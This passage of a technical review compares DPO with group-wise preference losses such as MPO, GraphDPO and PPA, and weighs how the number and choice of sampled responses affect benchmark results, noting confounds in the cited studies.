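*GroupDPO*, the most systematic comparison, trained Gemma 3 4B and two Olmo models (7B and 32B), all of which had previously received only imitation training. A pool of 16 models answered prompts from an Olmo 3 preference dataset, and a reward model scored the answers. For the two smaller models, the eight highest-scoring responses to each prompt formed the good set and the eight lowest the bad set. The 32B model trained on four of each.

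Every run used the same prompts and the same scored responses, and lasted up to 1,139 steps. The group-wise losses therefore had access to the same labels as DPO, but processed eight times as much response text (four times as much for the 32B model). The scores below are averages over 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction-following (13 for Gemma).

| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 7B | Olmo 32B |
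|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitation training | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Imitation of the good set | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random good–bad pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best-versus-worst pair | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Mean-margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| All-pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |

Compared with training on a random pair, the group-wise losses gained 2.4 to 3.5 points on the 7B Olmo model and 1.0 to 3.1 on the 32B. On Gemma, the best of them tied with DPO and the other three scored lower. *GroupDPO* concludes that groups consistently beat single pairs, which fits the Olmo results but not the Gemma result.

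The row for the best-versus-worst pair is the fairest test of how much discarding responses hurts performance, because many developers build their datasets that way. In that row, the four group-wise losses' average lead over DPO shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.9 on the 7B model, and from 2.1 to 0.2 on the 32B model. Choosing the two most extreme responses therefore recovered about two-thirds of the gain on the 7B model and nine-tenths on the 32B model, while still discarding 14 of 16 responses or six of eight. All-pairs, the best of the four losses, kept leads of 1.5 and 1.2 points, but choosing it after seeing the scores favours the group-wise side.

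Tuning also favoured the group-wise losses over DPO on best-versus-worst pairs. On the two smaller models, the group-wise losses and random-pair DPO were each tuned over four values of $\beta$, the constant that scales the implicit scores, while best-versus-worst DPO was run only at $\beta=2$. At that value on Gemma, it still scored higher than three of the four group-wise losses.

The overall averages don't show how results differed between mathematics and other tasks. On the 32B model, moving from a random pair to the best-versus-worst pair raised the mathematics average from 52.8 to 59.4 but lowered the average on other tasks from 59.0 to 57.7. All-pairs scored 59.6 in mathematics and 59.5 on other tasks, so almost all of its gain over the random pair came from mathematics, while almost all of its gain over the best-versus-worst pair came from other tasks. On the 7B model, all-pairs beat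 both versions of DPO in both categories.

Small differences in these scores may not be meaningful. The researchers tested the models on the mathematics benchmarks every 100 steps and reported either the version that did best on them or the version from the end of training, whichever did better. The same benchmarks count towards the final average, so the scores are somewhat inflated. There are also no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

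### What happens without the likelihood term

All the preference methods in the table included a likelihood term. Without it, the results on the 7B model were very different. At $\beta=2$, DPO on random pairs finished training with an average of 45.6. All-pairs finished at 11.3, softmax at 8.8, MPO at 4.5 and mean-margin at 2.1. The mean-margin model scored zero on every mathematics, reasoning and coding benchmark.

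Before the collapse, the best versions of the group-wise runs, from steps 200 to 300, scored between 42.2 and 46.1, against 45.8 for DPO's best. So the extra responses had brought no clear gain even then. A larger $\beta$ might have prevented the collapse, but *GroupDPO* ran this test at only one value.

This complicates the main result, because the likelihood term covers every response in the good set. A group-wise run therefore imitates eight good responses per prompt, while DPO imitates one. The extra imitation could explain part of the gain, but it can't explain all of it, because imitating the same eight responses without any contrast gave only 42.7. The gain seems to need both a contrast between good and bad responses and enough imitation to keep that contrast from making every response less probable.

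### How many responses are enough

The same study varied the number of responses on the 7B model. With two responses, all four losses reduce to DPO, so the first column below gives DPO's score at the same $\beta$.

| Loss | $\beta$ | 2 responses | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs | 2 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Softmax | 2 | 48.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 50.9 |
| MPO | 5 | 46.5 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
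| Mean-margin | 15 | 43.3 | 45.4 | 49.8 | 51.2 |

With all-pairs training, the first doubling of the number of responses per prompt added 2.1 points, the second 1.1 and the third 0.3. Training with the softmax loss gave worse results at sixteen responses. DPO on the best and worst of sixteen responses scored 50.5, about the same as all-pairs training on four.

Mean-margin appears to benefit most from larger groups, but much of its rise is probably due to tuning. The researchers used $\beta=15$, which had worked best with sixteen responses, for the smaller groups as well. That value works poorly for single pairs, where DPO scored 48.5 at $\beta=2$ and 43.3 at $\beta=15$. The mean-margin loss therefore started from a lower score than it would have if $\beta$ had been tuned separately for each group size.

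### Fresh samples on mathematics

*GroupDPO* also tested on-policy training, in which the responses come from the model being trained. Qwen3 4B generated eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program checked the final answers. DPO used one correct and one incorrect solution, chosen at random. This is a reasonable baseline because the labels don't rank the correct solutions or the incorrect ones, so there is no best-versus-worst pair to choose.

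With the likelihood term, DPO averaged 45.7 on six mathematics benchmarks, and the group-wise losses averaged 46.6 to 47.6. Imitating correct solutions alone gave 43.1. Without the term, DPO scored 43.5 and the group-wise losses 44.1 to 46.6, so here using groups helped even without the term. But these are each run's highest scores from tests every five steps, and several runs without the term collapsed later. All methods generated the same number of solutions per problem and trained for 100 steps, but the group-wise losses again trained on more of the generated text.

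### MPO on existing responses

Gupta and colleagues tested MPO on the four responses that UltraFeedback provides for each prompt. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is the share of comparisons a model wins against a fixed opponent, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. They trained the DPO baseline themselves on the same prompts and scored responses, so the main difference in data is that MPO also used the responses that DPO left out.

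The table includes three other methods that use the whole set. One applies DPO to every pair. Another, InfoNCA, trains the policy to match a probability distribution computed from the quality scores. The third is a version of MPO that contrasts a single good response with all the others.

| Method | Mistral 7B, win rate (%) | Llama 3 8B, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 16.6 | 16.9 |
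| DPO, every pair | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| MPO, one against the rest | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| MPO, weighted | 20.3 | 20.1 |

MPO beat DPO by 1.8 and 1.5 points, and weighting the responses by their quality scores roughly doubled the lead. The weighted version uses more detailed labels as well as more responses, so the unweighted results are a better estimate of how much the extra responses helped.

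Those leads are small relative to the test's uncertainty. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so if each comparison counted as a simple win or loss, a win rate near 17% would have a standard error of about 1.3 points for each model. Similar results on two models make chance less likely to explain the leads, but other benchmarks only partly agree. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical prompts, MPO scored 13.2 to DPO's 12.7 with Mistral, and 18.4 to DPO's 18.5 with Llama.

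All three methods in the middle rows had access to more of the response text than DPO, but only one of them beat it, and on only one of the two models, so more text is not enough by itself in this setting. DPO on every pair did worse than DPO on one pair, whereas the all-pairs loss in *GroupDPO* was the best loss for both Olmo models. The two methods differ slightly, since the *GroupDPO* version never compares two good responses or two bad ones. With only four responses, comparisons between near-equals make up a large part of the total and have the least reliable labels.

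### A copied baseline on fresh responses

Gupta and colleagues tested MPO on fresh samples. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct generate five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and trained on the top two and bottom two. MPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.0%, compared with 40.3% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, MPO scored 46.2 and DPO scored 32.6.

The results for this DPO model come from the *SimPO* paper, not from a new training run. *SimPO* used PairRM to score the responses, while the MPO experiments used a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The two results therefore differ in the number of responses used for training, the samples themselves, the reward model and the training runs. The reward model alone can make a large difference, as *SimPO* showed when it switched to a stronger one.

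The other experiments give a rough idea of how much of the 8.7-point gap might be due to MPO. When the same researchers trained both methods on the same UltraFeedback scores, the gap for the base version of Llama 3 was 1.5 points. With fresh samples from Mistral, where the DPO figure was also copied, it was 1.4 points (28.2 against 26.8). If MPO's real advantage on fresh Llama responses were similar, more than four-fifths of the reported gap would have some other cause. That advantage could be larger, because fresh responses and existing ones are different kinds of data. Measuring it would require a DPO run on the Skywork-scored responses.

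The comparison over several rounds of training has the same weakness. After three rounds with Llama 3, MPO reached 53.75% and a competing method, SPPO, reached 38.78%, but the SPPO figures come from the SPPO paper. The comparison between plain and weighted MPO is more reliable because both models trained on samples from the same pipeline. Weighting added 1.3 points with Mistral and 3.1 with Llama.

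### GraphDPO and the effect of ties

Liu, Sun and colleagues gave every preference method eight fresh responses per prompt. DPO used only the best and worst of the eight, a stronger baseline than a random pair. All methods used the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule, but training continued until convergence, so the number of steps could differ. The models were two versions of Qwen3 4B. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (APPS), with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

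| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best-versus-worst | 87.1 ± 0.8 | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 68.4 ± 1.1 |
| PRO | 88.8 ± 0.2 | 82.3 ± 1.8 | 68.8 ± 0.4 |
| LiPO | 89.7 ± 0.6 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| MPO | 90.0 ± 0.4 | 84.5 ± 0.4 | 67.7 ± 0.7 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 ± 0.3 | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.7 |

On GSM8K, all four group-wise losses in the table beat DPO. But using all eight responses was not enough by itself, since GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, also used all eight and scored only 85.6. On APPS, where programs can pass any fraction of their tests and the labels are the most detailed, PRO, LiPO and MPO finished within about a point of DPO, and only GraphDPO was clearly ahead. LiPO's advantage over DPO, at most 2.7 points, is a better guide to what an established group-wise loss adds than GraphDPO's, which is about five.

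A test with only two responses per prompt helps explain GraphDPO's lead. In this setting, GraphDPO and PRO have the same basic loss, except that GraphDPO skips ties and PRO puts tied responses in an arbitrary order. GraphDPO still scored 88.8 on GSM8K, compared with 86.7 for PRO. Ties must have been common, because the model solved 81% of test problems before training. If it had an 81% chance of solving each training problem, two attempts would both succeed or both fail 69% of the time. Skipping ties thus added about two points with the same number of responses, though this test used one run per setting.

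The same result raises a doubt about the DPO baseline. With two random responses, GraphDPO is essentially DPO without ties, plus a separate penalty for drifting from the reference model, yet it scored higher than DPO did with the best and worst of eight. A better-chosen pair from four times as many samples should not do worse, so ties, the lack of that penalty or chance may have lowered the baseline's score. GraphDPO's own scores at different group sizes give a cleaner estimate of the gain from using more responses. It scored 88.8 with two responses, 92.0 with four and 92.4 with eight. This gain of 3.6 points is smaller than the 5.4 points over the DPO baseline, and nearly all of it comes from going from two responses to four.

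Even the 3.6 points come partly from having more usable problems, not just from richer comparison. GraphDPO gets no training signal from a problem if all its sampled answers are right or all are wrong. At a success rate of 81%, two samples would include both a right and a wrong answer for 31% of problems, and eight samples would for 81%. A method that kept only one correct and one incorrect answer would also benefit from this increase. A verified solution has a similar effect. Adding one to each pair of samples raised GraphDPO's accuracy from 88.8 to 91.8, almost as high as eight samples without it.

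GraphDPO's 2.4-point lead over MPO on GSM8K is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. With right-or-wrong labels, GraphDPO's main term is the softmax loss, which scored 47.3 to MPO's 47.6 in the fresh-sample test in *GroupDPO*. The lead is probably due partly to the rest of the training recipe.

Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute the method's gains on APPS to its more detailed labels. They grouped 400 problems by the number of distinct quality levels among eight samples from the original model. Accuracy rose by 16.8 points on problems with two levels, 25.9 on those with three and 36.2 on those with four or more, but the last group has only 13 problems. The two-level group has 329, even though only 47% of the 400 problems showed more than one level, so it must include many whose samples were all equally good or bad. Such problems are often either already solved or far out of reach, which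 leaves any method less room for improvement. The gains are also measured against the original model rather than DPO, so they don't isolate the effect of detailed labels.

### The same responses compared in different ways

Two studies kept the scoring rule fixed and changed only how the loss compared the responses. In *MPPO*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback without a reference model. Their method scores each response by the policy's average probability per token. They tried several losses on the same prompts and GPT-4 scores. The single-pair loss used two responses per prompt, and the others used all four.

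| Comparison | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best against one random response | 5.96 | 19.1 |
| Best against the other three, merged | 6.16 | 21.6 |
| Best against the other three, separately | 5.84 | 5.1 |
| All six pairs, separately | 5.72 | 14.6 |
| All six pairs, merged | 5.77 | 7.8 |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | 5.87 | 5.4 |

One of the five multi-response losses scored higher than the single pair on both benchmarks, and the other four scored lower on both. Xie and colleagues conclude that using all the responses helps if the loss promotes only the best one and treats the rejected responses together.

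That explanation is doubtful because the two losses are nearly the same. The merged loss adds up the best response's three leads before applying the logistic function, while the separate loss applies it to each lead and then adds up the results. This makes little difference when the leads are small, as they are here because the scores lie between 0 and 1. If the best response leads each of the others by 0.1, both losses push in the same direction, with a strength per comparison of 0.43 for the merged loss and 0.48 for the separate one. Such similar losses should not produce Arena-Hard scores as far apart as 21.6 and 5.1. Unstable training, the learning rate or chance probably played a large part, which equally weakens the evidence for the winning loss and against the others.

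Zhao and colleagues ran a larger set of comparisons to test PPA, their ranking-metric loss. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they combined UltraFeedback's four responses with five from a Llama 3 model, scored all nine with a reward model and kept eight. They then trained Qwen2 0.5B for one pass with each method, using the same prompts, scored responses, batch size and number of steps. The DPO baseline trained only on the best and worst of the eight responses, so it used a quarter of the response text. Scores are win rates, in percent, against the model before preference training.

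| Loss | Independent reward model | Reward model that labelled the data | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-worst pair | 60.8 | 56.9 | 58.0 | 52.8 |
| Best against the other seven | 60.3 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 55.0 |
| All 28 pairs | 63.8 | 60.5 | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Hinge, all 28 pairs | 63.3 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 53.8 |
| LiPO | 62.3 | 59.0 | 58.7 | 55.3 |
| Plackett-Luce | 63.0 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 53.1 |
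| PPA | 64.3 | 61.4 | 61.6 | 53.4 |

Averaged over the four judges, every loss that used all eight responses beat the single pair, by between 1.0 and 3.1 points. But the gain depended on the judge. With all 28 pairs, the DPO loss gained 3.1 and 3.7 points on the two reward models but lost 0.7 on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. The Plackett-Luce loss showed the same pattern. One of the two reward models had also labelled the training data, so a higher score from it may partly reflect a closer fit to its particular way of scoring. Only PPA and the hinge loss gained about three points or more on AlpacaEval.

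Human ratings don't show a clear difference between PPA and either DPO or LiPO. Twenty raters compared 300 pairs of answers across three match-ups, or about 100 per match-up if the pairs were evenly divided. They preferred PPA to DPO 55% of the time and to LiPO 54% of the time. With 100 comparisons, two equally good methods would often score five points away from 50% by chance, so these results are compatible with no difference. Raters clearly preferred PPA to the model before preference training, choosing it 68% of the time.

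### Richer comparison or more training text?

Zhao and colleagues argue that the number of responses matters more than the number of comparisons. With the same eight responses, comparing the best one with the other seven gave an average of 58.1 across the four judges, while using all 28 pairs gave 58.7. Four times as many comparisons therefore added only 0.6 points, whereas going from two responses to eight, and from one comparison to seven, had added 1.0. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from exposure to more responses, but the differences are small, and the move from two responses to eight also increased the number of comparisons.

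A cleaner control would train DPO on several different pairs from each prompt until it had processed as much text as the group-wise loss. With sixteen responses per prompt, eight separate good–bad pairs would use every response once. None of the reported experiments includes such a run. This control would be especially informative for all-pairs, because random-pair DPO has the same average gradient. So over a long enough run with small steps, DPO on newly drawn pairs should move the policy in nearly the same direction.

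The advantage of all pairs over random pairs is a less noisy gradient estimate at each step. Consistent with this, *GroupDPO* reports that the all-pairs gradients were smaller on the 7B model and had fewer large spikes. A developer can therefore use extra computation either for more responses per step or for more steps. This choice exists only if new random pairs are drawn throughout training. If the dataset stores one pair per prompt, the policy never trains on the other responses, however long training lasts.

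### More prompts or more responses per prompt

All the comparisons so far gave both methods the same prompts, but a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between sampling more responses to each prompt and covering more prompts. Gupta and colleagues come closest to testing this tradeoff. They trained Mistral 7B with MPO and DPO on different fractions of the data, and MPO with 25% of the data had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO with 50%.

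They describe this as an advantage at a constant budget of prompts and responses, which is correct if the budget means the amount of training text. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts. Using a quarter of them with four responses each gives 64,000 training responses, as does using half of them with two each. With the same amount of text, fewer prompts with more responses each did better. This is the best evidence in these studies that the benefit doesn't come only from more training text, although it is limited to one model and one benchmark.

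If the budget is measured in scored responses, MPO's advantage is even greater. DPO requires scores for all four responses to pick the best and worst, so its run would need 128,000 scored responses, while MPO would need only 64,000. But a developer short of labels could instead generate just two responses to each of 32,000 prompts and train on those pairs. That would match MPO's budget for generation, scoring and training text. The pairs would be less clear-cut than best-versus-worst pairs, and the experiment did not test this approach.

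In Pukdee and colleagues' tests of reward models, sampling two responses per prompt reached the same accuracy as sampling sixteen, with half as much generation. This is compatible with the previous finding, though it seems to point the other way, because those reward models trained on only two of the sixteen responses. Sampling many responses to find one pair takes a lot of generation per training example, whereas MPO spreads that generation over every response it trains on. The number of responses worth sampling therefore depends on how many of them the loss will use.

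## Training experiments: which responses to keep

In the *GroupDPO* experiments on two Olmo models, training on only the best and worst responses recovered most of the advantage that group-wise losses had over training on a random pair. A developer who keeps two responses per prompt, or a handful, may therefore lose little if they are the right ones. Several experiments have tested which responses to keep.

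### More samples, weaker pairs

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the usual rule of training on the best and worst responses, but with far more samples per prompt than developers normally generate. They used two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered the UltraFeedback prompts, the reward model ArmoRM scored the answers, and DPO trained the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.75% before this training.

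| Responses sampled (N) | 2 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 31.86 | 45.23 | 46.88 | 42.98 | 43.11 | 42.01 |

Increasing the number of sampled responses from two to five added 13 points, and increasing it to 20 added less than two more. With more than 20, the model scored lower than it had with five. The other three models' scores fluctuated or declined as the number grew, in one case after a slight rise.

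Most current pipelines use sample sizes well below those at which this decline occurs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt, scoring them with an AI judge and pairing the highest with the lowest. The decline matters more to developers who hope to improve a model by generating more responses, since under this pairing rule the extra samples either don't improve the model or make it worse.

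### Twenty-one kinds of pair

To find a better rule, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their rewards. They then picked seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. They made a separate dataset for each of the 21 possible kinds of pair and trained four models on each dataset, 84 in all.

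None of the 84 trained models did worse than the model it started from, but the choice of response pair mattered a great deal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 48.18% when the chosen response lay at $\mu+2\sigma$ and the rejected one at $\mu-2\sigma$. The usual rule scored about three points lower with five samples and five points lower with the same 200. When the two responses were close together, at $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu+\sigma$, the win rate was only 34.63%.

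A smaller set of runs with 400 samples per prompt gives a clearer picture of where the rejected response should come from.

| Chosen response | Rejected: lowest | $\mu-2\sigma$ | $\mu-\sigma$ | $\mu$ | $\mu+\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 42.01 | 49.09 | 48.27 | 48.21 | 42.32 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 39.35 | 50.71 | 48.41 | 46.79 | 35.15 |

In the table from Xiao and colleagues, anything from an average response to a fairly bad one seems to work about equally well, although they single out $\mu-2\sigma$ as the crucial position. Most of the differences within this range are under two points, and a win rate near 48% on AlpacaEval 2 has a standard error of roughly 1.8 points. The drop at the lowest response is much larger, and it appears with both 200 and 400 samples.

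This gives some support to Tunstall and colleagues, who avoided the lowest-scoring response when they built Zephyr's dataset. They picked a response at random instead, which is less attractive with many samples because half the time the pick scores above the mean, where the two responses in a pair start to get too close in score.

### The remedy and its price

Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all N responses as the chosen response and the worst of five drawn at random from the N as the rejected one. As N grows, the chosen response keeps improving, while the rejected one stays about as bad.

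They describe the worst of five responses as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but if rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The rule probably works because the plateau is wide, even though it misses $\mu-2\sigma$. Under this rule, all four models improved as N rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. Results with a second reward model rose similarly, then levelled off.

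The gain requires generating and scoring many more responses. For 60,000 prompts, 200 samples each makes 12 million responses, against 300,000 with five, and training still uses only two per prompt. Changing the loss may achieve as much with less computation. With 400 samples and a rejected response at $\mu-2\sigma$, DPO reached 49.1%. The *SimPO* paper reports 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO, both with the ordinary rule and five samples. On Arena-Hard, however, the 400-sample model scored highest at 37.3, followed by SimPO at 36.5 and the published DPO model at 35.2.

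### Why the worst response might be a bad teacher

Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting. They tracked the training loss on six of their datasets, and the best-versus-worst pairs had the lowest loss without producing the best model. Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that extremes move outwards as samples accumulate. With normally distributed rewards, the expected gap between the best and worst of N responses is roughly

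$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

The logistic loss takes this gap as its input. When the gap is large, the loss is already close to zero and leaves little to learn, so training fits the peculiarities of outliers.

The argument is incomplete because the DPO loss depends on the policy's implicit scores, not the reward model's. The implicit scores start at zero however far apart the rewards are. A wide reward gap can bring the loss close to zero quickly only if it also makes the two responses easy for the policy to distinguish.

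The size of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses doesn't explain the results either. In the 400-sample table, moving the chosen response down from the highest to $\mu+2\sigma$, with the lowest response as the rejected one, narrows the gap but lowered performance by almost three points. Moving the rejected response up from the lowest to $\mu-2\sigma$ narrows the gap by a similar amount but raised performance by seven points. The lowest response itself seems to be the problem. The worst of several hundred samples may often be an outlier, such as a garbled or truncated answer, which the policy can learn to avoid without learning what separates a good answer from an ordinary one. Such pairs would also have the poor connectivity that Pukdee and colleagues describe. Reading a few dozen of these responses would largely settle the question.

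Part of the decline is hard to explain. Under a normal distribution, the worst of 60 responses lies on average 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, only slightly further than the recommended 2. Yet using it as the rejected response gave 42.98%, about five points less than the recommended position gave with 200 samples. Either the rewards have a longer lower tail than a normal distribution, or chance accounts for part of the difference.

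### Does the chosen response matter more?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, studied the same problem by holding one side of the pair fixed. They collected responses from several models to 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to sort five responses per prompt into best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had previously received only imitation training.

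When the worst response was always rejected, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 26.7%, 30.9% and then 36.5%. The choice of rejected response made much less difference. When the best response was always chosen, the win rate was 36.5% with the worst response rejected and 33.6% with the high one rejected, and the other two results fell in between. The same asymmetry appeared with a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts.

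When the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses is larger, the chosen response is usually better too, so Pan and colleagues also tested the two effects separately. Raising the quality of both responses while keeping the gap about the same added 8.7 points when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same added 1.4 and 0.8 points.

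Their theory concerns the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and the two are independent, that policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula is symmetric in chosen and rejected responses, since halving $\pi_l$ changes the ratio as much as doubling $\pi_w$. The argument for an asymmetry is that two sets of rejected responses may differ only where chosen responses are rare, in which case the ratio stays about the same where chosen responses are common.

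Pan and colleagues also infer that the chosen responses set a ceiling on quality. This holds exactly when $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, because the formula then reduces to $\pi_w$. But developers commonly set $\beta$ to 0.1 or less. At 0.1, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, so a response twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected has its weight multiplied by about 1,000. The policy can then concentrate on what distinguishes the chosen responses and, in principle, surpass their average quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the work behind Olmo 3's preference data, reports that training can succeed even when the chosen response is weak.

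Rejected responses added almost nothing when Pan and colleagues kept the best responses as the chosen ones and had the current policy generate the rejected ones during training. DPO scored 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for simply imitating the chosen responses. Their mathematical analysis predicts this when $\beta$ is small, but the result doesn't hold in general. In the Olmo 3 experiment, imitating the stronger model's responses made the policy worse, while training on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses improved it.

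### Where the findings clash

Both groups found that the chosen response should come from near the top. They disagree about the rejected one, whose choice changed the win rate by only three points in one study and by more than 20 in the other. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different pool sizes they tested. In the five-tier experiment, which used a small pool, pairing the best response with the worst worked best. Xiao and colleagues found that this pairing began to hurt at 60 or more samples, a larger pool than the five-tier experiment used.

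Newer work on code suggests that the source of the rejected response matters. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompts and chosen responses fixed and changed only which model wrote the rejected programs. All the rejected programs failed at least one test, so a pass-or-fail label would not distinguish them. A student model with 14 billion parameters wrote correct programs 59.73% of the time when the rejected programs came from a model of its own size, and 63.28% of the time when they came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Unit tests graded the student's programs, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

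Cai and colleagues suggest that a large model's failures are often too similar to the right answer to offer much contrast. This agrees with the poor results for close pairs. They also found that rejected programs worked better when the reference model gave them a low probability than when it gave them a higher one (63.14% against 61.88% for one source). So a low probability does not in itself make a rejected response harmful, at least when the response is a real attempt at the task.

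Improving the chosen response does not always help. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, used the same starting model as Pan and colleagues and ranked prompts by the average reward of the model's responses, treating a low average as a sign of difficulty. They tried to make the hard prompts more useful for training by improving their chosen responses. Taking the best of 20 samples instead of five left the win rate slightly below the 34.4% from the ordinary data. Taking the chosen response from a 70-billion-parameter model gave 34.4% in one version of the test and 26.1% in another.

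Dropping hard prompts altogether worked better. Training on the easiest 30% of prompts gave 38.9%, compared with 33.5% for a random 30%. A response can apparently be too good for the policy to learn from, and which prompts to keep may matter as much as which responses. But a stronger Llama model learned about equally well from hard and easy prompts, so dropping hard prompts may not help more capable models.

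### Keeping one response in 29

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) discarded far more and used a different selection principle. Mistral 7B generated four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, scored each response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws in reasoning and could deduct up to 0.15 points from all three scores.

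A response counted as good if all three of its scores were at least 7 and as bad if all three were at most 4, provided the scores did not vary too much. The filter discarded all other responses, keeping 1,871 of 54,236 (3.45%), split almost evenly between good and bad. The training loss, KTO, requires only a good or bad label for each response, so the kept responses did not have to form pairs. This matters with such a strict filter because only 614 prompts had both a good and a bad response left.

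| Share of responses kept | 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 3.45% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score | 7.05 | 7.15 | 7.20 | 7.25 | 7.50 | 7.18 |

Training on a random sample of 1,871 responses gave a score of 7.10, so filtering produced a better result with the same amount of data. But Mistral scored 7.41 before any of this training, so on MT-Bench careful selection mostly kept training from lowering the score. IFEval offers better evidence of a real gain because it uses fixed rules to check whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit. The filtered data raised IFEval accuracy from 52.7% to 57.3%, while the random sample raised it only to 52.8%.

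The model's score rises suspiciously sharply as the share of responses kept falls from 5% to 3.45%. Without the fourth evaluator, the filter kept 2,043 responses and the model scored 7.24. Adding that evaluator removed another 172 responses and raised the score by 0.26, more than removing the first 52,000 had. The counts are also odd, because dropping the variance limit of 2.5 raised the number of responses kept from 1,871 to about 4,300. Three scores between 7 and 10 can exceed that limit only if two are near one end of the range and one is near the other, and the same is true of scores between 1 and 4. Unless the comparison also loosened the score thresholds, more than half of the responses that passed them must have had this unusual pattern.

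When Yao and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama 3.1 8B, a similar share passed the filter, but the MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.80. Mistral's mathematics score also fell, from 6.45 to 5.70, perhaps because the conciseness evaluator penalized long derivations. The filter reduces training time but not total computation. Generating, scoring and training took 13.8 GPU-hours, of which training took 0.6, while training DPO on 10,000 ready-made pairs took 2.0 GPU-hours.

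Keeping only responses with very high or very low scores doesn't contradict the warning against extremes, because the two kinds of extreme differ. With four samples per prompt, a response with a very low score is a failure that the model produces fairly often. The filter also selects prompts, since 1,871 responses can cover at most 14% of them. Some of its benefit may therefore come from leaving out prompts the model learns little from, as in the experiment with easy prompts, and the random sample does not control for this.

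### One good response and several bad ones

Another option is to keep a few responses per prompt, more than a single pair but fewer than the whole set. In *AMPO*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) used the best response as the only good one and selected $k$ of the others as bad ones. The loss is a variant of their weighted MPO loss without a reference model. They compared three ways of selecting the bad responses.

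The simplest rule selects the $k$ lowest-scoring responses, but they may all make the same mistake. The second rule turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm then sorts the responses into $k$ groups, and the rule selects the lowest-scoring response from each.

The third rule, Opt-Select, looks for a set $S$ of $k$ responses that lies close to all the others, and especially to the poor ones. It minimizes

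$$\text{Cost}(S)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\bar r-r_i}\,\min_{j\in S}d_{ij}$$

where $r_i$ is a response's reward, $\bar r$ the average reward and $d_{ij}$ the distance between two embeddings. The idea is that making one response less probable also makes similar ones less probable, so a few well-placed bad examples can suppress many. An exact solution is slow for large N. A quicker method starts with a random set and swaps responses in and out until no single swap lowers the cost.

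Suppose that in the five-response example, A, B and C give the same explanation in different words, while D and E share a factual error. Let the distance between responses be 0.2 within each group and 1 across groups, and let $k$ be two. The first rule selects D and E, which have a cost of 1.79. Clustering the four candidates groups B with C and D with E, so the second rule selects C and E. Opt-Select also selects C and E, because they have the lowest cost, 0.49. Training now penalizes the shared error in only one response, but it also penalizes C, which is close to the best answer.

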